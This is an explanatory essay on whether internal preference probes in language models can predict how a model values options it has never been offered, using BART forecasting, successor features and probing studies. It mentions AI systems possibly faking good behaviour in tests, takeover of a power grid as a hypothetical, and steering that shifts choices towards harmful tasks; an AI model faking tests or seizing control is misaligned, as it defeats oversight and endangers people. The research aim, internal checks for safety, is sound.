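# Whether neural networks' internal value representations extend to unseen kinds of options

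## What would it mean for a network to value an option it has never been offered?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the program performs its task well. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text, and further training turns them into assistants.

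These models also make choices. When a model is offered two tasks and can do whichever it picks, its picks form a pattern. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that Google's Gemma-3-27B strongly prefers mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. Researchers have found patterns in a model's internal numbers that predict which task it will pick, and in some models they can reverse the pick by changing those numbers. Would the same patterns show how the model would value something that nobody has ever let it choose?

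People ask because some options are too dangerous to offer as a test. Giving an AI system control of a power grid would show whether it misuses that control, but if it did, the damage would already be done. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers need good behaviour on dangerous inputs but can train and test only on safe ones. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself, since he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. The problem is harder with AI systems because they might fake good behaviour in tests, and fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable. Carlsmith still expects a great deal from ordinary behavioural testing. Examining a system's internals is a second source of evidence, and it would be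 most useful where a behavioural test is too dangerous to run.

### Activations, features and probes

A network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, and that list is its *activation* for the input at that layer. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries. Suppose instead a toy network with only two, which produces the following (all the figures are invented):

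| Input | Activation | 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second | 0.8 × first − 0.6 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice cream | (3.4, 1.2) | 3 | 2 |
| snow | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 0 |
| hot sweet tea | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 1 |

Neither entry of the activation means anything obvious by itself, but the third column is high for cold things and low for the hot one, and the fourth follows sweetness. Each recipe corresponds to a *direction*. If you draw the activations as points and the recipe as an arrow, the result measures how far along the arrow each point lies. Coldness and sweetness are *features* of this network, meaning properties of the input that it represents, here as directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition. They call a structure a feature only if it predicts the presence of the concept and changing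 it changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

If every feature were a direction, an activation would simply be a sum of features, each in its own strength:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the input has that feature. The toy network represents ice cream as three parts cold plus two parts sweet. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known real example from early work on word representations, in which adding a male-to-female direction to the numbers for "king" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

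The sum is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction captures. Real networks may also have far more features than their activations have entries. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles like the toy's, so a measurement along one also includes a little of the others.

Nobody hands researchers the recipes. To find one they fit a *probe*, a simple model that takes an activation and outputs a guess at some quantity. They run many inputs through the network, write down the activation and the true quantity for each, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

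$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

come out close to the truth. This leaves the network itself untouched. The quantity can be a temperature, a part of speech, or a score worked out from the model's own choices, and in that last case the weights $w$ form a *preference vector*.

Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, and that later layers may never use it. The probe may also depend on something that merely correlates with the target. So researchers follow up with *steering*, adding a vector to the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

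### Cold, or good

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of content using the example of an ice cream, which can be represented as both cold and good. "Cold" is a *descriptive feature* because it concerns what the thing is like. "Good" belongs to an *evaluative representation*, an internal state that encodes how favourable the thing is to the model in its present context.

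In data, a representation of value can be hard to tell apart from a representation of features that correlate with value. Suppose the toy network prefers sweet things and, to a lesser degree, cold ones, so that its choices fit scores of 3.5 for ice cream, 1.5 for snow and 0 for hot tea. A probe that adds one point per unit of sweetness and half a point per unit of coldness will predict those scores perfectly, even if nothing in the network represents "good". *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raises this concern about its own results, since a probe that detects maths problems will look like a probe for preference if the model happens to prefer mathematics. More subtly, a system might represent "this action leads to food", which would correlate with value nearly everywhere but still be a description.

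One way to distinguish a representation of value from a representation of topic is to keep the option fixed and change what the model favours. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona, their preference vector began to score harmful tasks above benign ones. The topic of the tasks can't explain this reversal.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that an option can carry an evaluation that appears nowhere in its description. The researchers had each model write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through the model again and, only during the turns about one of the zones, steered it with a vector derived from passages about good and bad moods. After switching the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was identical across conditions,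 and only the stored intermediate results differed. In five of the seven models tested, positive steering reliably shifted the choice towards the steered zone and negative steering shifted it away, with larger shifts under stronger steering. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, so the value seems to have attached to the zone itself.

Here, "good" means favourable in a way that is relevant to choice, and it implies nothing about feeling. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current experiments don't adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, judgements that something is valuable, the attribution of feelings to someone, and role-play. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used sentences whose moral worth varied independently of their grammar, or of the price of the things they mentioned, and reports that some models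 conflate moral, grammatical and economic value. A direction labelled "good" might therefore partly represent correct grammar.

### What "unseen" can mean

Control of a power grid is presumably a *never-offered option* for today's chatbots, meaning that they have never been in a position to choose it. Their training text still contains many descriptions of power grids, blackouts, and people who wanted to cause them. The term describes only the network's history of choices, and the condition is weak enough that a maths problem written this morning also meets it.

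An option is *new to the probe* when the data that researchers used to fit the probe contained no options of its kind. For example, leaving out all mathematics would make mathematical options new to the probe without changing what the network has learned about mathematics. An option is *new to the network* when it is unlike anything in the network's own training data. The power grid is not new to the network. Whether it is new to the probe depends on whether the researchers included hypothetical choices about such things, as some do.

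A probe can work on new examples of familiar kinds but fail on an unfamiliar kind. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data. On other kinds of data, their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points, to near zero for some combinations of model and dataset. Those probes detected harm rather than measuring value, so the drop may not be the same size for value probes. The drop can also be smaller. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes that estimate a model's confidence performed reasonably well on new datasets within a domain, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematical reasoning.

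A value representation can work on new kinds of cases. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the model Qwen3-8B that is meant to indicate whether the model is on the right track. The researchers built it from one set of criteria for success, then tested it on 25 others by using it to distinguish text before the criterion was met from text after. It scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

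Even a result like that doesn't show what happens with options that are new to the network. Researchers leave a held-out criterion out of the data used to fit the probe, but the network may have seen many like it in training. A network may have no direction for material it has rarely seen. Lee and colleagues report a study of two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, which represent the relation between a country and its capital as a direction. The study found no such direction for the relation between a company and its chief executive, which appear together less often in the training text. This evidence concerns facts rather than values, and the company and executive pairs were rare in training, not absent. Still, it suggests that a probe can work across familiar topics and yet have nothing to measure on topics the network has barely learned.

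The power grid is an intermediate case, since the network has read about power grids but has never been offered access to one. An evaluative representation concerns the present context, and reading a paragraph about a power grid is a different context from having a working login to one. A probe could therefore be accurate on every text about infrastructure and still be wrong when the network has a real login. Carlsmith makes a similar point about behaviour, arguing that moving to dangerous inputs can trigger dynamics that safe inputs never do.

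### Before and after the network meets the option

There are two ways to get a number for an option the network has never been offered. The first, *reading from a description*, is to give the network a text describing the option, record the activation, and apply the probe to it. For example, entering the words "iced lemonade" into the toy network produces the activation (4.2, 0.6), from which the probe reads a value of 4.5.

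*Reading from feature weights* means calculating an option's value from how the network weighs its features, without running the network. In the toy example, the weights are half a point for cold and one point for sweet. Someone also has to specify how cold and how sweet lemonade is. If it is three parts cold and three parts sweet, its value is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 3, which is again 4.5.

The two readings agree because the toy example is simple and the list of features was complete. If the network had also represented lemonade as sour, and sourness had lowered its value, the first reading would have been lower but the second would not have changed, because sourness was not on the list. The same could happen with the power grid if a researcher listed "gives control over others" and "hard to reverse" but forgot that the network also represents the takeover as a crime.

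The first method has a different drawback. To read a value from a description, we have to make the network represent the option, so before we get a number, the network has already processed the option, at least in words. The wording can matter as well. Gilg and colleagues found that a short instruction such as "you adore cheese" is enough to raise the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. The method therefore measures how the network evaluates the option as this text presents it.

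Only the second method gives a reading before the network encounters the option. Activations exist only while a network processes an input, so until someone mentions the power grid, the network has no activation for it and therefore no evaluation of it in the sense defined above. It has only a disposition to compute some evaluation, given its parameters, if the option comes up. A reading from feature weights is a forecast of that evaluation. Researchers can check the forecast against a reading from a description and, for harmless options, against an actual choice. For the power grid, they would have to rely on the forecast, the reading from a description, and whatever reasons they have to think that weights measured on ordinary options still hold there.

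## How could known features give a value to a new option?

The simplest forecast multiplies the strength of each feature by the weight the network gives it, and adds up the results:

$$v(x) = w \cdot f(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly option $x$ has feature $i$, and $w_i$ is how much one unit of that feature adds to the option's value. Suppose a network weighs helpfulness at 2, harm at −3 and power at 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show what weight real language models put on power.) The network has chosen among options like the first three in this table, but nobody has ever offered it the last:

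| Option | Helpfulness | Harm | Power | Weighted sum | Sum with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| explain a proof | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| manage a team's calendar | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| write an insult | 0 | 2 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| take over a power grid | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | −3 |

Taking over the power grid scores 2 × 0 − 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 0. Doing nothing also scores 0 because it has none of the three features, so we would expect the network to be indifferent between the two.

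The last column adds an *interaction*, a term that depends on two features together. Here it is −0.5 × harm × power, so harm lowers the value further when the option also gives power. The takeover now scores −3, so the forecast changes from indifference to refusal. None of the familiar options combines harm with power, so the extra term is zero for all of them, and both formulas fit the network's past choices equally well.

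### From a preference vector to feature weights

A probe is one possible source for the weights. If an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, and $p$ is the preference vector, then the probe's output (leaving out its constant) is

$$p \cdot h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i (p \cdot \phi_i)$$

This has the same form as the weighted sum, with $p \cdot \phi_i$ as the weight of feature $i$. In the ice-cream network, the preference vector is (1.1, −0.2). Its dot product with the cold direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5, and its dot product with the sweet direction (0.8, −0.6) is 0.88 + 0.12 = 1. These are the half point for cold and the full point for sweetness in the toy example.

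A linear probe can't multiply harm by power, but if the network already combines them into a separate feature for abuse of power, the probe can weight that feature like any other. The value is then still a weighted sum of features. To predict the value of a takeover, a forecaster still has to know that the sum includes this feature and how strongly a takeover would activate it.

### When the sum carries over

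Known features can predict the value of a new option only if the network represents whatever matters about that option as features that already have weights. If a takeover has a property that no earlier option had, the weight of that property can't be estimated from past choices. The prediction must also use the strength with which the network would represent each feature. Even if a researcher correctly rates a takeover as very harmful, that rating will give the wrong forecast if the network represents the takeover as a routine repair.

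The feature weights must be the same for the new option as for the old ones. Gemma's feature weights apparently changed when Gilg and colleagues gave it the evil persona. Even fixed weights are useful only if someone can estimate them, and past choices may not be enough to determine them all.

Any interactions between features must also be known. The table shows how large an error a missing interaction can cause, and why a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a new option will be valued correctly.

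Finally, the strengths should stay near the familiar range. The table's familiar options have a power of 0 or 1, and the takeover has 6. Suppose power really contributes 0.6 × power − 0.1 × power². That is 0 at a power of 0 and 0.5 at a power of 1, the same as the straight line. At 6 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 0, so the takeover would be worth −3 even without an interaction. Many dangerous options are extreme in this way, so this condition is hard to meet in the cases people care about most.

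### A railway that nobody had ridden

Economists faced the same problem with new products. If people's tastes concern whole goods, economists can't use tastes for existing goods to predict tastes for a new one. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want the characteristics of goods, and that each good is a bundle of them. A meal, for example, has nutritional and aesthetic characteristics. A new good is a new mixture of characteristics that people already care about. Lancaster also allowed that goods used together may have characteristics that neither has alone, which is much like an interaction between features.

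The economist Daniel McFadden tested a forecast of this kind in the 1970s, when the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called BART (Bay Area Rapid Transit). His team surveyed travellers before it opened, predicted how many would use it, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. McFadden (2002) recounts in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the team forecast BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, and that it carried 6.2 per cent. The official forecast had been about 15 per cent.

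The method is set out in more detail by his colleague Kenneth Train. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, fitted weights to the choices of 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. Each minute of walking lowered an option's value by 0.069, and each minute aboard a bus lowered it by 0.026, so a minute's walk counted for as much as 2.7 minutes on the bus. The model then turned values into probabilities with a formula known as the *multinomial logit*:

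$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

This formula depends only on the differences between values. Two options valued at 0 each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one is instead valued at −3, its chance falls to about 5 per cent, so the interaction in the power-grid example would reduce the predicted rate of takeovers from one in two to about one in twenty. Researchers can also use such a formula to estimate values from a language model's pairwise choices, by finding the numbers that best predict those choices. The number found for an option is its *fitted utility*.

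To add BART, Train calculated its travel times and costs, applied the weights from the earlier survey, and put the resulting values into the formula alongside the others. This step assumes that the odds between two existing options don't depend on what else is available. He then compared the predictions with what a sample of workers did after BART opened:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (%) | Actual share (%) |
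|---|---|---|
| driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| shared car | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| bus | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The BART rows add up to a forecast of 12.3 per cent, compared with an actual figure of 6.8 per cent. This total is closer to the official forecast than to the actual figure, and almost all of the error comes from overestimating how many people would walk to the station.

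The famous 6.3 per cent figure probably comes from a second calculation that Train also reports. It removes walking to BART as an option, along with the four people in the sample who walked to BART. The predicted shares are then 55.8 per cent for driving alone, 22.9 for a shared car, 14.9 for the bus and 6.3 for BART. McFadden gives the same four figures, and his actual shares also match Train's. He doesn't mention an exclusion, but he does write that the team was "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. Nobody could have made the exclusion before BART opened, because only the result showed which option to leave out.

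Train considered whether the assumption about odds had caused the error. If bus and BART are close substitutes, a formula that treats them as independent will predict too much public transport. Two alternative models without that assumption still overpredicted public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original, so the assumption explained at most part of the error. Train also found no significant differences between BART and the bus in how people valued a minute of walking, waiting or riding.

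The combined effect of everything the model had left out did differ. Each option had a constant to stand for its unlisted attributes, and since nobody had yet ridden BART, Train gave BART reached on foot the same constant as a bus reached on foot. In a model fitted after BART opened, the constant for BART reached on foot was significantly lower, so something unlisted about walking to BART put people off. The walking times to bus stops were also wrong, because the team had taken them from a plan for 1980 that included bus routes not yet introduced. Train called these conclusions tentative.

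McCarthy (1982) later reported, from other surveys taken before and after BART opened, that the weights of a pre-BART model carried over in time. Once the model was updated to include BART, its predictions were also generally accurate. Together with Train's tests, this suggests that stable weights were the easier condition to meet. For the power grid, the comparable danger is that a researcher measures the weights on helpfulness, harm and power correctly but then assumes that everything else about a takeover matters as much as it did in ordinary tasks.

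### Tea jelly and beetroot custard

The BART forecast shows that a weighted sum can predict some choices about a new option, but not that commuters compute anything like one. In an experiment published in 2013, neuroscientists in London and Oxford looked for such a process in the brain. They made 13 foods from pairs of familiar ingredients that people had not tasted together, including tea jelly, beetroot custard, and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Nineteen volunteers saw the foods but could not taste or smell them. They chose between pairs of foods in a brain scanner, knowing that they would have to eat their choice from one of the trials. Afterwards, an auction measured how much they would pay for each food.

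During the choices, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose and fell with the value of the food the person chose. To find out where that value came from, the researchers relied on brain cells' tendency to respond less when the same thing comes twice in a row. They had taught the volunteers to imagine a specific food when they saw a specific shape. If imagining tea jelly involves the cells that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after tea than just after avocado. Early in the experiment, it was weaker in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In the prefrontal region, tea also produced a weaker response after jelly than after an unrelated ingredient, possibly because using the two together had linked them.

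A second group had tasted each new food once beforehand, and most of these effects were smaller in that group. In the first group, the response to the new foods also changed over the session, although nobody had tasted anything. The researchers interpret this to mean that people at first assemble a new food from memories of its ingredients, but no longer need to after tasting it once or imagining it many times, because they then have a separate representation of it.

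The brain seems to have built the new option out of known parts. But the experiment didn't test whether the value of tea jelly was the value of tea plus the value of jelly. It might not be, just as someone could like both pesto and Nutella, another of the 13 combinations, but dislike them together. The strength of the link between two ingredients correlated with how much people valued the combination, even after controlling for how much they valued the ingredients. Combining ingredients may therefore create features that neither has alone, and a forecaster who knew only the ingredients would miss them.

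Some evidence from other primates suggests that the same region matters for new choices. Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues report in *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys* that the medial frontal cortex of macaques takes part in choices between options the animals have never experienced.

### Successor features

A food has its features when someone eats it, but much of what matters about taking over a power grid happens later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn reward, has a version of the weighted sum for options whose effects unfold over time. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the expected reward for a single step as a weighted sum of that step's features:

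$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $\phi$ the list of feature strengths for that step. The value of an action is the reward the system expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Since every reward uses the same weights, they can come outside the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

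The *policy* $\pi$ is the system's rule for choosing actions, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The *successor features* $\psi$ are the total amount of each feature the system expects if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy.

This calculation uses the weights from the power-grid example and a discount of 0.5. An action gives one unit of power now, then two units of helpfulness and one of power at the next step, after which the task ends. Its successor features are 0.5 × 2 = 1 for helpfulness, 0 for harm, and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for power, so its value is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75. If the weight on power changes to −2, the system can use the same successor features to calculate the new value, 2 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −1, without relearning what the action leads to.

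Linearity costs little here, because Barreto and colleagues put no restriction on what counts as a feature, and the reward itself could be one. The restrictive assumption is that the same features, with new weights, describe the rewards of every new task. The environment must also work as before, and someone must supply the new weights or let the system learn them from rewards. Because successor features depend on the policy, they give the value of an action only if the system carries on as it used to. To do better on a new task, the system can store the successor features of several old policies, apply the new weights to all of them, and take the action with the highest value under any of them. The paper proves that this loses at most

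$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

compared with the best possible policy for the new task. The loss can be larger when the new weights $w$ are further from the nearest old ones $w_j$, when features can be larger ($\phi_{\max}$), and when the estimates of value have a larger error $\epsilon$.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance also improved on the other 8. But the researchers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it already had the relevant feature for each unseen task. In another experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose rewards kept changing, and it learned its own features from the first 20 tasks. Over 250 tasks, its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features.

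These experiments change the weights in a fixed environment, whereas a forecast about the power grid keeps the network's weights and changes the option. The multiplication is the same, but the unknown is now $\psi$, what the system expects to follow from an action it has never taken. The guarantee doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that the estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every action, including untried ones.

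### Working out the consequences

Chess players often rate a position with a weighted sum of the pieces, counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen. This scores giving away a queen at −9, even when the sacrifice is the best move because it forces checkmate two moves later. Sensible piece values still don't account for the opponent's replies, so a player has to work through those to see that the move is best.

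Bornstein and Daw (2013), in *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards*, describe *model-based* decisions, in which someone uses knowledge of how events lead to one another, such as a mental map or an opponent's likely reply. They consider this knowledge critical for choosing among new options. In terms of the formulas above, the value of an option is then an average over its possible outcomes $o$:

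$$v(x) = \sum_o P(o \mid x)\, v(o)$$

Feature weights can give the value of each outcome, $v(o)$, but valuing a new option $x$ also requires the probability that it leads to each outcome, $P(o \mid x)$, which the weights don't provide. Successor features store part of this calculation in advance, but the stored result becomes wrong if the environment changes.

The average features of the outcomes are enough to calculate their average value if value is a plain weighted sum, but not if the formula includes an interaction. Suppose an attempted takeover has an even chance of ending in a blackout, with harm 2 and power 0, or in complete control, with harm 0 and power 12. The averages are harm 1 and power 6, as in the table, and the formula with the interaction gives −3. But neither outcome combines harm with power. The blackout is worth −6 and complete control is worth 6, so the true average is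 0.

A language model might do such a calculation within its layers, or in writing before it answers. Researchers can't tell from its choices alone whether it did, because a utility fitted to those choices has the same form whether the model used stored weights or thought ahead. To find out, they could keep an option's description the same but change what the model has learned about its consequences, for example by teaching it that a certain login opens only a simulated grid. A forecast based on the description's features would stay the same, so if the model's choice changes, the forecast has left out something the model worked out.

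## What value representations have been found in language models?

The power-grid example used invented weights. To replace them with real ones, researchers need to measure how much a language model favours each of many options, then find something in its activations that matches those measurements.

### From choices to fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 one-line descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked each model which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B", a format called a *forced choice*. Because a model's answer can change with the order of the options, or when the same question is repeated, they asked each question several times in both orders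 and recorded how often the model chose each option.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats an option's utility as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. On each occasion, the language model picks whichever option happens to be higher. The chance that it picks $x$ over $y$ is then

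$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a coffee mug has 0, each with a spread of 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model picks the kayak 76 per cent of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, the same gap in averages gives 92 per cent. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable, and the average it finds for an option is that option's fitted utility.

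The 500 options form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After each round of questions they refitted the utilities, then asked mostly about pairs whose options had similar estimated utilities and had so far appeared in few questions.

As with the multinomial logit, predictions depend only on the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every average wouldn't change them, so a fitted utility of 0 doesn't mean indifference. To compare a takeover with doing nothing, a researcher would have to include doing nothing as an option.

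The method assigns utilities even to a model that answers at random, so they are meaningful only if they predict the model's choices well. They predicted choices better in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a mug, and the mug to the kayak, whereas random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The utilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, also stayed similar when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into six other languages.

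These answers are stated preferences, since a model that picks the kayak doesn't get one. This lets researchers ask about options that are never actually offered, such as becoming Google's chief technology officer, which is on the list. But a model might not act as it answers. In a partial check, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but these choices were also hypothetical.

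Gilg and colleagues measured preferences more closely tied to action by giving the model two tasks and telling it to choose one and complete it. Because the choice determined what the model did next, it counts as a *revealed* preference. The 6,000 tasks came from real conversations with ChatGPT, a standard set of instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put values in conflict. A chatbot can do all of these tasks by writing text, so its choices had real but small consequences.

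### A probe for utility

Gilg and colleagues looked for these utilities inside the model by showing it one task at a time and recording the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model would start to answer. Because the prompt contains no second task, whatever the probe picks up must be something the model computed about that one task, not the result of a comparison.

Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, and the researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, an ordinary fit could reproduce every training utility exactly and still be useless on new tasks. They therefore used *ridge regression*, which looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

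$$\sum_i \left(w\cdot h(x_i)+b-\mu_i\right)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term adds up the errors in the predicted utilities, and the second penalises large weights. The researchers chose the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, using another 1,000 tasks, and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. The resulting weights $w$ are the preference vector.

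On the test tasks, predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba (1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none). A probe with a high correlation can still mispredict many individual choices. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the same project, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 correctly predicted which task the model chose in 77 per cent of pairs. Most of the pairs were of tasks with similar utilities, which probably explains some of the errors.

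Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on the stated preferences of three Llama models from Meta, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe performed near chance in the smallest model and improved with size. In the largest, it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A comparison of four Qwen and Llama models likewise found smaller errors in larger models. This may mean that larger models represent utility more clearly, but their preferences are also more consistent, which makes their choices easier to predict.

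### Three tests for an evaluative representation

Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling the preference vector an evaluative representation, to distinguish "good" from descriptions such as "cold" or "mathematical". The vector's output must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts. The output for a given task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes. Steering along the vector must change what the model chooses.

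To test how well a description of the task alone could predict the utilities, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a *text encoder*, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The encoder represents the content of the task but isn't the model making the choices. Its probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen did, and the gap was wider on topics that the researchers had left out of the training data. This makes topic detection a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because a large chat model may have better descriptive features than the encoder.

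The persona experiment is a harder test. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They then supplied a ready-made answer that carried out the request, and read the probe at the end of that answer. They did this with no persona, and again after telling Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the score for their benign partners:

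| Probe trained on | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| the text encoder's output | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With no persona, both probes scored the benign tasks higher. Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored the harmful tasks higher, while the encoder's probe still scored the benign ones higher. The encoder had the whole conversation as input, including the persona, so the reversal seems to need something that Gemma computes and the encoder doesn't. But the encoder's gap between benign and harmful tasks also shrank by 2.22 points, compared with a change of 5.67 for the preference vector, so some of the preference vector's change may come from the wording of the conversation and not from a new evaluation.

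The clean reversal also appeared in only one setting, at the end of a text in which the model appears to have already done the task. When the researchers read the probe at the end of the request, before any answer, the gap between harmful and benign tasks shrank towards zero but didn't reverse in either model. In Qwen it didn't reverse after the answer either. Shrinking alone is weak evidence, because a persona called Aura, which claims to have inner experience but doesn't like cruelty, also shrank the gap. The reading's position matters for never-offered options because a reading from a description is taken before the model has answered.

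Smaller changes in preference do show up before the model answers. Gilg and colleagues gave the models ten-sentence biographies and varied one sentence to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. They compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task matching the subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Because the other nine sentences stayed the same, the general character of the biography can't explain the result. The probe might still be responding to a match between the task and a stated interest, whether or not the model evaluates the task as good.

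### Changing the choice

For the steering test, the researchers put two tasks in a prompt and changed Gemma's activations at the words of each:

$$h' = h + c\,n\,\hat{p} \quad \text{(one task)}, \qquad h' = h - c\,n\,\hat{p} \quad \text{(the other)}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the preference vector scaled to length 1, $n$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent of the time at $c = -0.06$, which pushes the first task down and the second up, and about 99 per cent of the time at $c = +0.06$. Some of the 150 pairs had one harmful and one benign task, and Gemma's choices on these shifted about as much as on the others. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

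The researchers chose 0.06 as the end of the range after looking at the results, so they treat the range as exploratory. When they steered only one of two benign tasks, subtracting the vector could make Gemma avoid that task completely, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise that value.

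The earlier account had found a much weaker effect. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 per cent, even on 300 pairs where Gemma was already undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier vector came from layer 31 of Gemma's 62, where the probe predicted utilities best. Gilg and colleagues later tried 20 layers and found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at 23. The earlier effect also peaked at half the strength of the later one.

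The best layer for reading a preference isn't the best layer for changing it, and another experiment suggests why. The researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the activation at the end of the prompt from one run into the other. Copying it at any single layer up to 24 almost never changed the choice. Copying it at a single layer between 28 and 34 changed more than half of the choices, and from layer 35 it again changed almost none. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that Gemma chooses a task while processing the words of the options, stores the choice at the end of the prompt some layers later, and has finished using it by layer 35. If so, a vector added to the words of a task at layer 31 would come too late to have much effect.

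Steering also provides evidence against a rival explanation of the persona results, that the vector represents how well a task fits the instructions. Gemma under the evil persona chose the benign task when the researchers steered that task upwards. If the rival explanation were right, adding the vector should have pushed the persona towards harmful tasks wherever it was added. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exclude every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out.

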